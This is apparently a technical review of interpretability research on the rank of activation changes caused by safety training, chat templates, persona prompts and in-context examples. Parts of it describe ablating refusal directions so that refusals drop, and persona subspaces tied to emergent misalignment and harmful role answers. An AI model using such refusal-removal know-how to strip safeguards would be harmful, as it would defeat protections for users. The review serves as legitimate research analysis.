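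The template can therefore interfere with any comparison between a base model and its chat version. If the chat model receives a request inside its template and the base model receives it as plain text, the activation difference mixes the effects of training and formatting. Nakamura measured how much this mixture changes the rank. One of the measurements isolates the effect of the prompt by comparing a single model's activations with and without the template.

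*An Effective-Rank Audit of Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts* is probably another version of the same paper, since Nakamura's code repository is named "effective-rank-audit". Results under the two titles shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### Four difference matrices

Nakamura used the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The inputs were 200 harmful requests, on subjects such as fraud and cybercrime, and 200 harmless factual questions as controls. Each version received every input twice, as plain text and inside the template, which gives four activations per input and layer for each model. The four matrices have one row per harmful request.

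| Matrix | Subtraction | Does the prompt change? | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | trained model with template − base model on plain text | Yes | Yes |
| Template-matched | trained model with template − base model with template | No | Yes |
| Within-aligned | trained model with template − trained model on plain text | Yes | No |
| Difference-in-differences | template-matched difference − its average over the harmless questions | No | Yes |

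A toy case with one coordinate shows how these quantities relate. Suppose the activation for some request takes the following values.

| | Plain text | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 4 |
| Trained model | 1 | 7 |

The naive difference of 7 is the sum of the template-matched difference (3) and the template's effect on the base model (4). It is also the sum of the within-aligned difference (6) and the effect of training on plain text (1). Training changes this activation by 3 with the template and by 1 without it, so no subtraction can isolate a single effect of training. We expect such an interaction in real models because safety training uses the template. The difference-in-differences compares how training affects harmful and harmless inputs with the template always present, so it doesn't measure this interaction.

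*As a Language Model* (2026) uses the same crossed design, testing base and chat models with and without the template, to find out whether weights or formatting make a model refer to itself as a language model. It links the template's influence to a direction that can reproduce these self-references when added to the activations, so at least part of the template's effect may be a shift along one direction.

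### The ranks in components

Nakamura reports the 95% rank, computed without centring and averaged over layers, as a share of the model's dimensions. The table adds the number of components in brackets, calculated by multiplying the share by 4,096 for Llama and by 3,584 for the other two models.

| Model | Naive | Template-matched | Within-aligned | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
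| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0113 (46) | 0.0029 (12) | 0.0133 (54) | 0.0101 (41) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0095 (34) | 0.0048 (17) | 0.0168 (60) | 0.0119 (43) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0095 (34) | 0.0044 (16) | 0.0112 (40) | 0.0166 (59) |

In all three models, the effect of the template alone has a higher rank than the template-matched effect of training. In Llama, the template effect needs 54 components, which is 1.3% of the dimensions but more than a quarter of the maximum possible with 200 inputs.

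Isotropic noise with the same number of rows would need about 185 components. The template's effect is clearly more concentrated, but the comparison is too favourable because the activation differences include a shared shift and the noise does not. Suppose the template moved all 200 requests by the same vector, this shift held 92.4% of the energy, and the rest were isotropic noise. The shift would count as one component, and about 53 noise components would bring the total to 95%. The rank would again be 54, even though the changes specific to each request had no structure. Ruling this out would require the centred rank of the within-aligned matrix, but Nakamura reports centred ranks only for the template-matched one.

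The choice of token probably adds to the template's apparent rank. In plain text, the last token is the end of the request, which may vary between inputs. A chat template puts markers after the request, so the last token is the same marker for every input. The within-aligned difference therefore compares two different tokens, and it includes any information about the final word that is present only in the plain-text run. If the requests end in many different words, this alone could add many dimensions.

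The naive matrix has the same problem, but the template-matched matrix doesn't, because both models' inputs end on the same marker. Some of the drop from naive to template-matched may therefore come from comparing activations at the same token. One could test this by measuring at the same word of the request in both formats, as Usama and Chang do for system prompts. At the last word of the request, the opening part of the template would still affect the activation, but the markers that follow that word would not.

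The rank also varies widely between layers, which the averages don't show. In Qwen, the template-matched rank is 5 at layer 13, 19 at layer 18 and 49 at layer 24. A study of a single layer could therefore report almost any rank from 5 to 49 for the same model and inputs, depending on the layer chosen.

### What matching the template removes

When both models receive the template, the rank falls by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen. Nakamura attributes the drop to removing formatting variance, which had inflated the naive estimate. Using the template for both models does remove a confound, since they now process identical text. But without centring, the rank could have fallen either because the inputs differ less from one another or because the shift they share has grown.

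Nakamura's figures show how much the shared shift can change the measured rank. Subtracting the same vector from every row of the template-matched matrix gives the difference-in-differences matrix. This doesn't change the differences between rows, so the two matrices have the same spectrum after centring, even though their ranks are far apart before it.

| Model | Template-matched | After subtracting the controls' average | After full centring |
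|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 41 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 | 43 | 76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16 | 59 | 80 |

Subtracting one constant vector multiplies the rank by between 2.5 and 3.8. Correcting for the template changes the rank by a similar factor, so the whole effect could come from a larger shared shift in the matched matrix. Comparing the centred ranks of the naive and template-matched matrices would show whether it does. If the naive matrix also had a centred rank near 78, the template would have affected only the balance between shared and individual change.

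Such a shift is plausible because a base model has never learned what the markers mean. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given prompts in chat format. If the markers disturb a base model in the same way for every request, the disturbance enters every row of the template-matched matrix and lowers its rank. Nakamura used larger and different models, which may handle the markers better, but the same text can still affect two models differently.

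Other studies handle the mismatch differently. *Steering grids* gave its base model plain text and its chat model the template, and acknowledges that this mixes the effects of training and formatting. It suggests showing the base model a few examples in a matched question-and-answer format, which a base model could follow more easily. *LLM DNA* (2025) tried leaving the template off the chat models as well. It computes a signature from each model's responses and uses the signatures to predict whether two models are related. Accuracy was 1 to 3% higher without templates, and the paper considers this the fairer comparison with base models. However, that experiment tests what identifies related models, whereas a study of safety training needs the chat model in the format people use.

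*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses the same wording for the base and chat models but applies the chat template only to the chat model. It tests which attention heads, the parallel units in an attention block, retrieve the user's opinion and which retrieve the correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base and chat models share seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late ones. The chat model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The overlap suggests that much of the mechanism predates instruction tuning, but the larger effects in the chat model could come from training, the template or both.

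The way the rank of Nakamura's matched matrix changes with the threshold shows how large the shared shift is. The table gives the average over five middle layers for each model.

| Share of energy to explain | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 14.6 | 20.2 | 11.4 |

In Llama and Gemma, a single component accounts for at least 80% of the energy at each of these layers. Its cosine with the mean shift, averaged over all layers, is above 0.999, so the two directions are practically the same.

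Nakamura also checked whether the rank depends on the number of inputs. At layer 16 of Llama, the rank was 9 for 50 requests, 16 for 100 and 17 for 200. Noise would have given ranks of about 47, 93 and 185. At layer 21 of Gemma, the ranks were 12, 22 and 24. The sample size doesn't seem to determine these values, which supports the claim that the uncentred effect of training has few dimensions. But a plateau is easier to reach when one component already holds most of the energy, because little is left for the others to explain. We can't tell from this sweep whether the centred rank of 78, or the 54 components of the template's effect, would keep rising with more inputs.

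Resampling with replacement lowers the measured rank because it repeats rows. At the same layer of Llama, 200 resamples had a mean rank of 14.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6, which puts the mean about four standard deviations below the full-sample rank of 17. Nakamura therefore uses the resamples only to check relative variability and doesn't treat their range as a confidence interval.

### Why the leading direction needs a second correction

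Matching the template changes the rank a great deal but hardly changes the first singular direction. Nakamura compares this direction with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024, which is the trained model's average activation over harmful requests minus its average over harmless ones. The table gives the absolute cosine between the refusal direction and the first singular direction of each matrix, averaged over layers.

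| Model | Naive | Template-matched | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The shared shift is again the cause. Suppose training moves the activations for harmless questions by (10, 0) and those for harmful requests by (10, 3). Only the second coordinate distinguishes harmful requests, but the leading direction of the changes for those requests is (10, 3), whose cosine with the second coordinate is only 0.29. Most of this direction is a change that training makes for every input, perhaps to prepare the model to answer as an assistant. Subtracting the harmless average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 3), which points along the second coordinate.

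Full centring would have been wrong here because it subtracts the harmful requests' own average, (10, 3), which removes the shift in the second coordinate as well as the first. The subtraction has to use a control group, because only a comparison with other inputs shows which part of the mean shift is specific to harmful requests.

However, part of the agreement with the refusal direction follows from the algebra. Write s and c for the average activations on harmful and harmless inputs, with subscript t for the trained model and b for the base model. The mean row of the difference-in-differences matrix is

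(s_t − s_b) − (c_t − c_b) = (s_t − c_t) − (s_b − c_b).

The first bracket on the right is the refusal direction. The second is the same contrast in the base model, which presumably also represents harmful subjects differently from harmless ones. If the two contrasts were unrelated vectors of equal length, the mean row would have a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the refusal direction. Llama's cosine of 0.77 is only slightly higher. Qwen's is lower, which would happen if the base model's contrast were similar to the trained model's and largely cancelled it. If the leading direction follows the mean row, the cosine mainly measures the size and direction of the base model's contrast. The rise from 0.34 to 0.77 therefore gives less independent support for the refusal direction than it appears to.

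The harmless inputs were factual questions and the harmful ones were requests, so the two groups also differ in grammar and in the kind of answer expected. The direction may partly reflect these differences. Harmless requests with the same wording ("Write a guide to...") would be a stricter control.

We could apply the same subtraction to the template. We would average the within-aligned differences over the harmless questions and subtract this average from the within-aligned differences for the harmful requests. The mean of the remaining differences would be the effect of the template that is specific to harmful requests, with the weights held fixed. If this mean pointed along the refusal direction, the format alone would contribute to refusal.

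### Ordinary concepts are low-rank too

Nakamura's everyday contrasts are a useful comparison for both the chat template and safety training. The contrasts between English and French and between questions and statements needed 31 to 37 components in Llama and Gemma.

We would expect low rank if models represent such concepts linearly, meaning that a change from English to French adds roughly the same vector to every sentence's activations. Before centring, that vector dominates the spectrum.

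The template's effect is less concentrated than either contrast, with 54 components in Llama and 60 in Gemma. So a change of format that adds almost no content appears to have more dimensions than a change of language. The difference in last tokens could explain this. The choice of inputs also matters, because more varied texts produce more varied activation differences.

Nakamura also found a higher template-matched rank for the harmless factual questions than for the harmful requests: 24 compared with 12 in Llama, 34 with 17 in Gemma, and 18 with 16 in Qwen. Nakamura concludes that the effect of training is more concentrated on harmful requests than in general, although the gap in Qwen is small. Training may move harmful requests further in a common direction, or the requests may be less varied than the factual questions.

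### Rank and causal effect

Nakamura's ablation experiments also found that, in all three families, removing the leading subspace reduced refusals more than removing a random subspace of equal rank. The number of directions that mattered differed widely between families. A random subspace is a weak control because it is almost perpendicular to the leading one and, as *SteerCheck* (2026) found, a substitute direction tends to have more effect the closer it lies to the original.

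Directions with larger singular values did not always have larger causal effects. In Llama, the second direction was inert, and Nakamura also found that removing a larger group of leading directions sometimes had less effect than removing a smaller one. Nakamura suggests that the model may compensate for some combinations of removals, but says that the data can't confirm this. In Gemma and Qwen, the order of the singular values matched the effects on behaviour more closely.

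Two changes of equal rank can also differ in how well they withstand ablation. Nakamura trained small networks with 128 hidden units to follow an added rule, using methods meant to produce changes of increasing rank. The measured rank rose as intended, from 1 component for a single added direction to 22 for ordinary fine-tuning and about 51 for training that deliberately spread the change out. One network with a rank of about 51 kept following the rule after Nakamura removed 80 of its 128 dimensions, while another of about the same rank mostly stopped after losing 40. These networks have no chat template, so the experiment tests the rank measure but not the correction for formatting.

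## Whether different roles and texts share the same dimensions

Each prompt may change activations along only a few dimensions, while the changes from many prompts together fill much of the space. Suppose each of 100 prompts produces changes that span 5 dimensions. If all the changes lie in the same 5 dimensions, their joint span is also 5. If no two prompts share any dimensions, the total can reach 500. If 3 dimensions are common to all prompts and each prompt adds 2 separate ones, the total is 3 + 200 = 203. An engineer could monitor all 100 prompts with the same five numbers per token if they shared every dimension, but would need five different numbers for each prompt if they shared none.

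### What 275 roles have in common

The main evidence for shared dimensions comes from studies that prompt a model to play many roles. Roles are a good test case because persona prompts had the greatest penetration depth in Usama and Chang's experiment. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. It paired each role's five system prompts with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role from each of three models.

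Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI) or not at all. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens of the fully role-playing answers, and separately over those of the partly role-playing answers, so one role could supply two vectors. They then subtracted the average of all the role vectors from each vector and applied PCA.

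The table shows how many components explain 70% of the variance. The last column gives our estimate for isotropic noise with the same number of rows and dimensions.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% | Same threshold, isotropic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | about 260 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | about 270 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | about 230 |

The role vectors clearly share dimensions, although 70% is a much looser threshold than the 95% used for most of the ranks above. Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 character traits. For each trait, they subtracted the average activation under prompts that discourage it from the average under prompts that encourage it. It took four components to reach 70% in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama.

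The leading role component measures how closely a role resembles the model's default Assistant persona. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans are at the other. The order of the roles along this component was similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The second component ran roughly from collective to individual characters in Qwen and Llama but from informal to systematic ones in Gemma, and the third component differed even more between models. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) finds that within two smaller models, the order of personas along the leading components was stable across layers, with average rank correlations of about 0.70 to 0.85.

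Centring removes the change that all roles have in common, so the component counts leave it out. Lu and colleagues measured this change separately by subtracting the average fully role-playing vector from the default Assistant's average activation, and called the result the Assistant Axis. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the leading component was above 0.71 in every model. Roles therefore differ largely in how far they shift activations along a direction common to nearly all of them. Part of this pattern may come from how the answers were sorted, because the partly role-playing vectors include only answers in which the model still identifies as an AI.

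Averaging also lowers the number of components. If a role accounts for 10% of the energy in a single answer's activations and the rest varies independently between answers, averaging 1,200 answers divides the energy of that variation by 1,200 and raises the role's share to more than 99%. Averaging ten answers, the minimum that Lu and colleagues accepted, raises it to only 53%. Averaging also leaves one vector per role, so even if 100 prompts used 500 separate dimensions, their averages would span at most 99 after centring. The analysis therefore shows that the roles' mean shifts share dimensions, but not whether the changes around those means do.

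### Different prompts before the same text

The role vectors also include the effect of the answers' wording. A pirate and a consultant use different words, which produce different activations whatever the prompt. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on answers written by its chat version, and the first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat version's. Lu and colleagues suggest that base models already contain these axes, but the similarity could also arise because both models processed the same distinctive wording.

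Measuring activations before the answer begins is one way to avoid this problem. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) records them at the last token of each role prompt in a 94-layer Qwen3 model and uses the participation ratio to estimate the effective number of directions that represent the personas. This number was lower in a version of the model trained on insecure code, especially near the output, so training can change how many dimensions the personas share.

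Another solution is to keep the answer's text fixed. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) generated responses with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran the model on each response twice, with system prompts that described the same speaker first as dangerously reckless and then as cautious. Nadaf averaged the activation differences over the response's tokens, stacked the averages into a matrix with one row per prompt pair, and took the four leading singular directions. This gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subject areas, including code and sports.

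Overlap here is the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, which Saha and colleagues use as a stability score. It ranged from 0.479 to 0.545 across the six pairs of subject areas, with a mean of 0.513. Random four-dimensional subspaces of this model's 5,120 dimensions would have an overlap of 4/5120, or 0.00078. If the subject areas shared a single direction exactly and their other three directions were unrelated, the overlap would be about 0.25, so a single shared shift is not enough to explain the result.

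Comparing the persona prompts with Nadaf's other prompts is a stricter test than comparing them with random subspaces. Style prompts, such as formal versus casual, had an overlap of 0.801 across subject areas. Nadaf then combined the four areas into one eight-dimensional subspace for each kind of prompt. The persona subspace had an overlap of 0.182 with the style subspace and 0.097 with the topic subspace, roughly 110 and 60 times the overlap of about 0.0016 for random subspaces. Still, the persona directions overlapped nearly three times as much with one another across subject areas as they did with the style directions. In this one model, the same instruction uses many of the same dimensions for different texts but shares far fewer with other kinds of instruction.

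Prompts may also appear to share dimensions because they lead to the same decision. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) compared five categories of refused request, including copyright violations and deception, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each category, they subtracted the last-token activations for prompts the model complies with from those for matched prompts it refuses. The leading subspaces of the centred differences overlapped strongly between categories.

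Sharma and colleagues then removed the two directions that correlated most strongly with the model's preference for refusing over complying. Some pairs of categories still overlapped strongly, but others hardly did, so much of the original overlap had come from the shared decision about whether to refuse. The component for similarity to the Assistant could likewise account for much of the overlap between role vectors. Removing that component and recomputing the overlaps would show whether roles share anything more specific.

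### A separate subspace for each text

The case against sharing comes from an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong. tailcalled (2024), in *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, looked for the dimensions that Llama 3 8B needs to produce a given text. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the text and stack its vectors for every token and all 32 layers as the rows of one matrix.
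2. Compute the singular value decomposition and keep the n leading directions.
3. Run the model again, but let each layer add only the part of its update that lies along those directions.
4. Find the smallest n at which the text is no more surprising to the restricted model than to the original one.

Surprise here means the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the text. The restricted layer outputs x + f(x)P instead of x + f(x), where f(x) is the layer's update and P is the projection onto the n directions. For a short text about happiness as the meaning of life, n was 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions.

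The resulting subspace retained some of the text's subject matter. Without a prompt, the original model mostly produced mathematics questions, but when restricted to the subspace from the meaning-of-life text, it produced broken sentences about being happy.

To compare texts, tailcalled estimated the number of dimensions they share by adding up the squared cosines between their subspaces. Random subspaces with a and b dimensions would share ab/4096 on average. Four texts used about 64% of the 4,096 dimensions on average, or roughly 2,620 each, so two random subspaces of that size would share about 1,680. The measured overlaps were within about 1% of the values expected for random subspaces.

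That match with the random value doesn't rule out a small shared subspace. If two texts had exactly 125 directions in common and the rest were random, their overlap would exceed the random value by only 1%. Sharing the 19 components that Lu and colleagues needed for Llama 3.3 70B would raise the overlap by less than 0.2%.

A more sensitive follow-up with 1,291 texts stacked the directions of all the subspaces in one matrix, whose squared singular values count how many texts use each direction. These counts ranged from nearly all the texts down to about 625, or roughly half. The post concludes from this that the model has no domain-specific dimensions. However, the model had generated these texts without a prompt, and most were mathematics, so the sample could hardly reveal dimensions used only for other subjects.

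The counts are also inconsistent with each text using a random subspace. For 1,291 random subspaces, random matrix theory predicts that all counts would lie within about 36 of their average, whatever the average size of the subspaces. The observed counts spanned a range of more than 600, so some directions were much more widely shared than others. With only four texts, this structure would be hard to see, because random subspaces would already give counts from about 0.6 to 3.9.

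The size of each subspace is uncertain too. A text of 70 tokens gives 70 × 32 = 2,240 rows, which span at most 2,240 directions, so longer texts may appear to use more dimensions. The post describes the work as a null result from a few days of experiments and lists several choices that could have affected the result, such as treating each dimension as either used or unused.

### Whether the two results conflict

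The two experiments count different things.

| | Role vectors | Text subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the matrix | One average per role | Every token and layer of one text |
| What the rows describe | How a role differs from the average role | Everything the model computes for the text |
| Number of dimensions kept | Enough for 70% of the variance | Enough to restore the text's probability |
| Result | 4 to 19 | About 2,620 on average |

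A single model could produce both results. When Lu and colleagues analysed 18,777 answers to ordinary chat messages, the components of their persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the activation variance. They suggest the rest reflects the content and syntax of the answers. A role can therefore move activations along a few shared dimensions while the subject and grammar of each sentence move them along thousands more.

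Combining layers further increases the number of dimensions counted for texts. If a role needed 19 dimensions at each of the 32 layers, and no two layers shared any, an analysis of all the layers together would find 608. The LessWrong post raises the possibility that directions have different meanings at different layers.

The text experiment also doesn't compare prompts. Subtracting the activations for the same text under another prompt would cancel much of what it counts. It therefore can't show that prompts have separate dimensions, and the averages can't show that individual changes share them. A direct test would place 100 prompts before the same texts, find five leading directions for each prompt from half of the texts, and check how well those directions explain the other prompts' changes on the remaining texts. Like any comparison of subspaces, this test would again need noise carried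 through the network as a control.

The criteria for keeping dimensions matter as much as the choice of rows, because the 30% of the variance that the role analysis leaves out may still affect behaviour. In Lu and colleagues' results, an angel and a demon are at similar distances from the Assistant, but the demon role leads to more harmful answers. Across roles, position along the Assistant Axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it explained only 15% to 27% of the variation. Other directions, possibly ones with little variance, must account for some of the difference between harmless and harmful roles.

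### Small directions that change predictions

A direction that looks minor can have a large effect, as evidence from the unembedding matrix shows. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, sorted the directions of the final activation by how strongly this matrix amplifies them. The experiment used ten base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Xu replaced the part of the activation along the bottom 5% of directions with its average over other documents, which removed whatever was specific to the current text. The control was a change of the same length in a random subspace.

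Changes along the bottom directions moved the logits, the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, much less than random changes did. The squared distance was 0.09 to 0.29 times as large. Yet the probabilities and the prediction error changed several times as much, on average, as they did under random changes. The most probable token changed in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes.

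The reason is that distance weights all tokens equally, while a prediction depends mainly on the few plausible ones. Suppose a model assigns "cup" and "glass" a probability of 1/2 each. Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε moves the logits by a squared distance of 2ε² and changes the prediction by a KL divergence of about ε²/2. The same change to two very unlikely tokens moves the logits just as far but has almost no effect on the prediction. Xu found that the bottom 5% of directions accounted for several times 5% of the squared difference between the two leading tokens' unembedding vectors.

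When Xu removed the 20% of directions with the smallest singular values, the error rose on average by 0.11 to 1.24 nats (units of log probability) more than when random directions were removed. The tenth of documents with the largest extra error accounted for most of the total, while the median document showed almost none. In nine of the ten models, removing the 5% of directions with the largest singular values increased the error at least as much as removing the 5% with the smallest. The results therefore don't reverse the usual ranking of directions by singular value, but they show that a small singular value is not a safe reason to discard a direction.

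These singular values, like the variances in Acharya and colleagues' study of concept directions, come from the unembedding matrix, not from the activations or a difference matrix. Near the output, the bottom directions held 1.5 to 6.6 times their proportional share of the activation variance, so they are not simply the low-variance tail that PCA discards. Xu also tested only the final activation and leaves open whether the result holds earlier in the network, including at the middle layer, where the role vectors come from.

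The same possibility affects the text subspaces. The search keeps directions in order of their singular values, so if a few essential ones come late, it must also keep all the directions before them. The 1,886 dimensions may therefore be far more than necessary for that text. Ordering the directions by their effect on the text's probability could give a smaller subspace and could also change how much the subspaces of different texts overlap.

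## Examples in the context and rank-one updates

A prompt can also set a task by example. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", a language model will usually continue with "Lima", although the prompt never uses the word "capital". Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns the task from its input while its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. The examples can affect the answer only by changing activations, so we can ask how many dimensions those changes span, as we did for instructions and personas.

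*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that the effect of any context on a transformer layer is equivalent to a rank-one change in the layer's weights. This does not show that the activation changes are low-rank, because the theorem concerns the weight update for a single query, which would have rank one even if the context moved activations in thousands of unrelated directions.

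### The update for one query

In each transformer layer, the feed-forward block takes the attention output and begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output at the query token when the context is absent, and let a + δ be the output when it is present. We want a weight change ΔW that has the same effect as the context:

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ).

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW a = Wδ. One solution is

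ΔW = Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²,

because aᵀa = ‖a‖². This is a column vector times a row vector, so its rank is one (or zero if Wδ is zero). Everything after the multiplication by W receives the same input as before, so the output is the same too.

For a = (1, 0), δ = (0, 1) and W = I, the formula gives

```
ΔW =  0  0
      1  0
```

and (I + ΔW)a = (1, 1), which equals a + δ.

The equation only determines what ΔW does to the single vector a. In the example, the first column has to be (0, 1), but the second column can be anything. If it is (5, 7), the update has rank two and still satisfies the equation. Dherin and colleagues choose the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm and prove that it is unique and leaves all directions perpendicular to a unchanged. The update has rank one because they ask for the smallest matrix that satisfies one vector equation.

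Real transformers also have skip connections, which add the attention output directly to the residual stream. Some of the context's effect therefore bypasses W, and no change to W can reproduce it. Dherin and colleagues handle this by adding the vector δ to the constant bias at the end of the feed-forward block. Together, a rank-one matrix and this vector fully substitute for the context. They compare the matrix to known methods for editing single facts in a model, and the vector to steering vectors. But the vector is just the change in the attention output. In a stack of layers, each layer needs its own matrix and vector. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

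Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the theorem to every token position, to layers after the first, and to the arrangement of skip connections and normalisation that most current models use. If f is the full input to the feed-forward block without the context and g is the input with it, the update is

ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ / ‖f‖².

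They point out that this has rank one for any f and g.

They also show that the updates for all token positions still have rank one when stacked on top of one another. This is easy to misread as evidence that all positions change along one direction. Suppose f = (1, 0) and W = I, and the changes at two positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The stacked updates are

```
1  0
0  0
0  0
1  0
```

This matrix has rank one even though the two changes are perpendicular, because both updates act on the same f, the input for the query alone. For any other position, g − f also compares two different tokens, so it isn't an activation difference in the sense used so far.

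### Why the theorem sets no limit on the change

The derivation doesn't depend on where δ came from, so the identity also holds when δ is a random vector. Dherin and colleagues say that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. It also holds if a different mechanism, such as a recurrent network, replaces attention.

The theorem does not imply that the activation changes across queries lie in a few dimensions. Suppose d queries have the same a, and the context changes the attention output by the first coordinate vector for the first query, the second coordinate vector for the second, and so on. Every update has rank one, but the difference matrix is the identity matrix, which has full rank and d equal singular values. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, its 95% rank is 3,892.

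This happens because ΔW depends on the query, so each update describes only one row of the difference matrix, and a single non-zero row always has rank one. A translation also causes a rank-one change, but in that case rank one is a real restriction, because the same vector is added for every input.

To describe the effect of the context as a whole, we need a single update ΔW that satisfies ΔW aₖ = Wδₖ for every query k. If the vectors aₖ are linearly independent, the lowest-rank solution has rank equal to the dimension of the span of the vectors Wδₖ. If W is also injective, this is the rank of the difference matrix, so we still need to measure that matrix's spectrum. If two queries have the same a but different values of Wδ, no exact solution exists.

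Dherin and colleagues computed an approximate update of this kind, which they call a "thought patch", by least squares over up to 100 queries. They tested it in a single-layer transformer on linear regression. As the number of queries grew, the error on 100 new queries approached the error on the queries used for fitting. The test did not measure the patch's rank, but the rank of such a patch in a language model would be informative.

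The form of attention can limit the rank. Dherin and colleagues analyze linear attention, a simplified form that doesn't make the attention weights sum to one. Each context token adds a fixed vector to the output, multiplied by a number that depends on the query, so ten context tokens can change the output of one attention head along at most ten dimensions, whatever the queries are. In ordinary attention, the context also takes weight away from the query's own token, which adds a component that differs between queries and can raise the rank.

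Dherin and colleagues also interpret the updates from successive context tokens as steps of gradient descent, the usual method for training a network. They acknowledge that any sequence of additive updates can be written this way, so their experiment is better evidence for the interpretation. Adding examples to the context and training the weights on them reduced the error at similar rates, and the two kinds of weight change pointed in similar directions. This suggests that the context's effect resembles learning in these regression tasks, but it doesn't show that the effect has few dimensions.

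### Patching a subspace for the task

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, test the number of dimensions more directly. They start from a mathematical model in which the tasks themselves have few dimensions. Each input x is a vector of d numbers, and the correct output is the dot product of x with a hidden vector w that defines the task. For every task,

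w = Uβ,

where U has r perpendicular unit-length columns and r is much smaller than d. Only the r numbers Uᵀx affect the output, so learning the task means finding the r numbers in β.

For example, suppose inputs have two coordinates and the output is β times the first. The learner is given one example, the input (1, 2) with output β. If it uses only the first coordinate, it recovers β exactly. If it uses the shortest w that fits the example, it gets (0.2β, 0.4β), which gives most of the weight to the irrelevant coordinate.

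Tang and colleagues prove that the predictions of ridge regression split exactly into an r-dimensional regression and a contribution from the irrelevant directions, which they call leakage. With enough examples, the error in β depends on r and not on d. The size of the leakage depends on how strongly the relevant and irrelevant coordinates are correlated. But the low dimension is an assumption of this model, and Tang and colleagues say their analysis does not prove how a transformer works internally.

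In their main experiment, Tang and colleagues used 34 relations, such as country to capital, from CounterFact, a dataset of facts. Each clean prompt contained 12 examples of one relation and then a new query. A corrupted version broke the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers. In Llama-3-8B, copying the query token's whole activation from the clean run into the corrupted run had almost no effect in layers 0 to 14, and the effect rose steeply only after layer 21. They therefore worked at layer 30, near the end of the 32-layer model.

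They found the candidate subspace in three steps:

1. Stack the query-token activations in a matrix H, with one row per query, and the unembedding vectors of the correct answers in a matrix Y.
2. Compute the cross-covariance C = HᵀY/n, where n is the number of queries.
3. Take the leading singular directions of C on the activation side until they account for 98% of the summed squared singular values.

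This gave 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. The count stayed between 68 and 74 for prompts with 2 to 12 examples, but fell from 69 to about 61 as the estimate used more queries. Like Cheng and Kriegeskorte's alignment dimensionality, this count comes from a cross-covariance, so it isn't the rank of the change the examples cause. Shuffling the answers among the queries would show what count to expect when activations and answers are unrelated.

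To patch the subspace, Tang and colleagues computed

h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted),

where P projects onto the subspace. This adds only the part of the activation difference that lies in the candidate directions. They repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-7B and with a translation task in Llama, where the examples ("water → eau") showed without any label whether to answer in French or Spanish. In that task, the other run had Spanish examples in place of corrupted ones. The table gives the accuracy in each case.

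| What was patched | Llama, factual relations | Qwen, factual relations | Llama, French answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 32.5% | about 0% |
| Whole activation | 65.5% | 57.0% | 52.6% |
| Candidate subspace | 60.5% (73 dimensions) | 53.0% (45 dimensions) | 29.6% (92 dimensions) |
| Everything outside it | 40.0% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| Clean prompt, for reference | 66.0% | 57.0% | 73.0% |

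For the factual relations in Llama, patching the subspace closed 78.8% of the gap between the unpatched run and the clean prompt. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions closed none of it. In the translation task, patching the subspace closed 40.5% of the gap.

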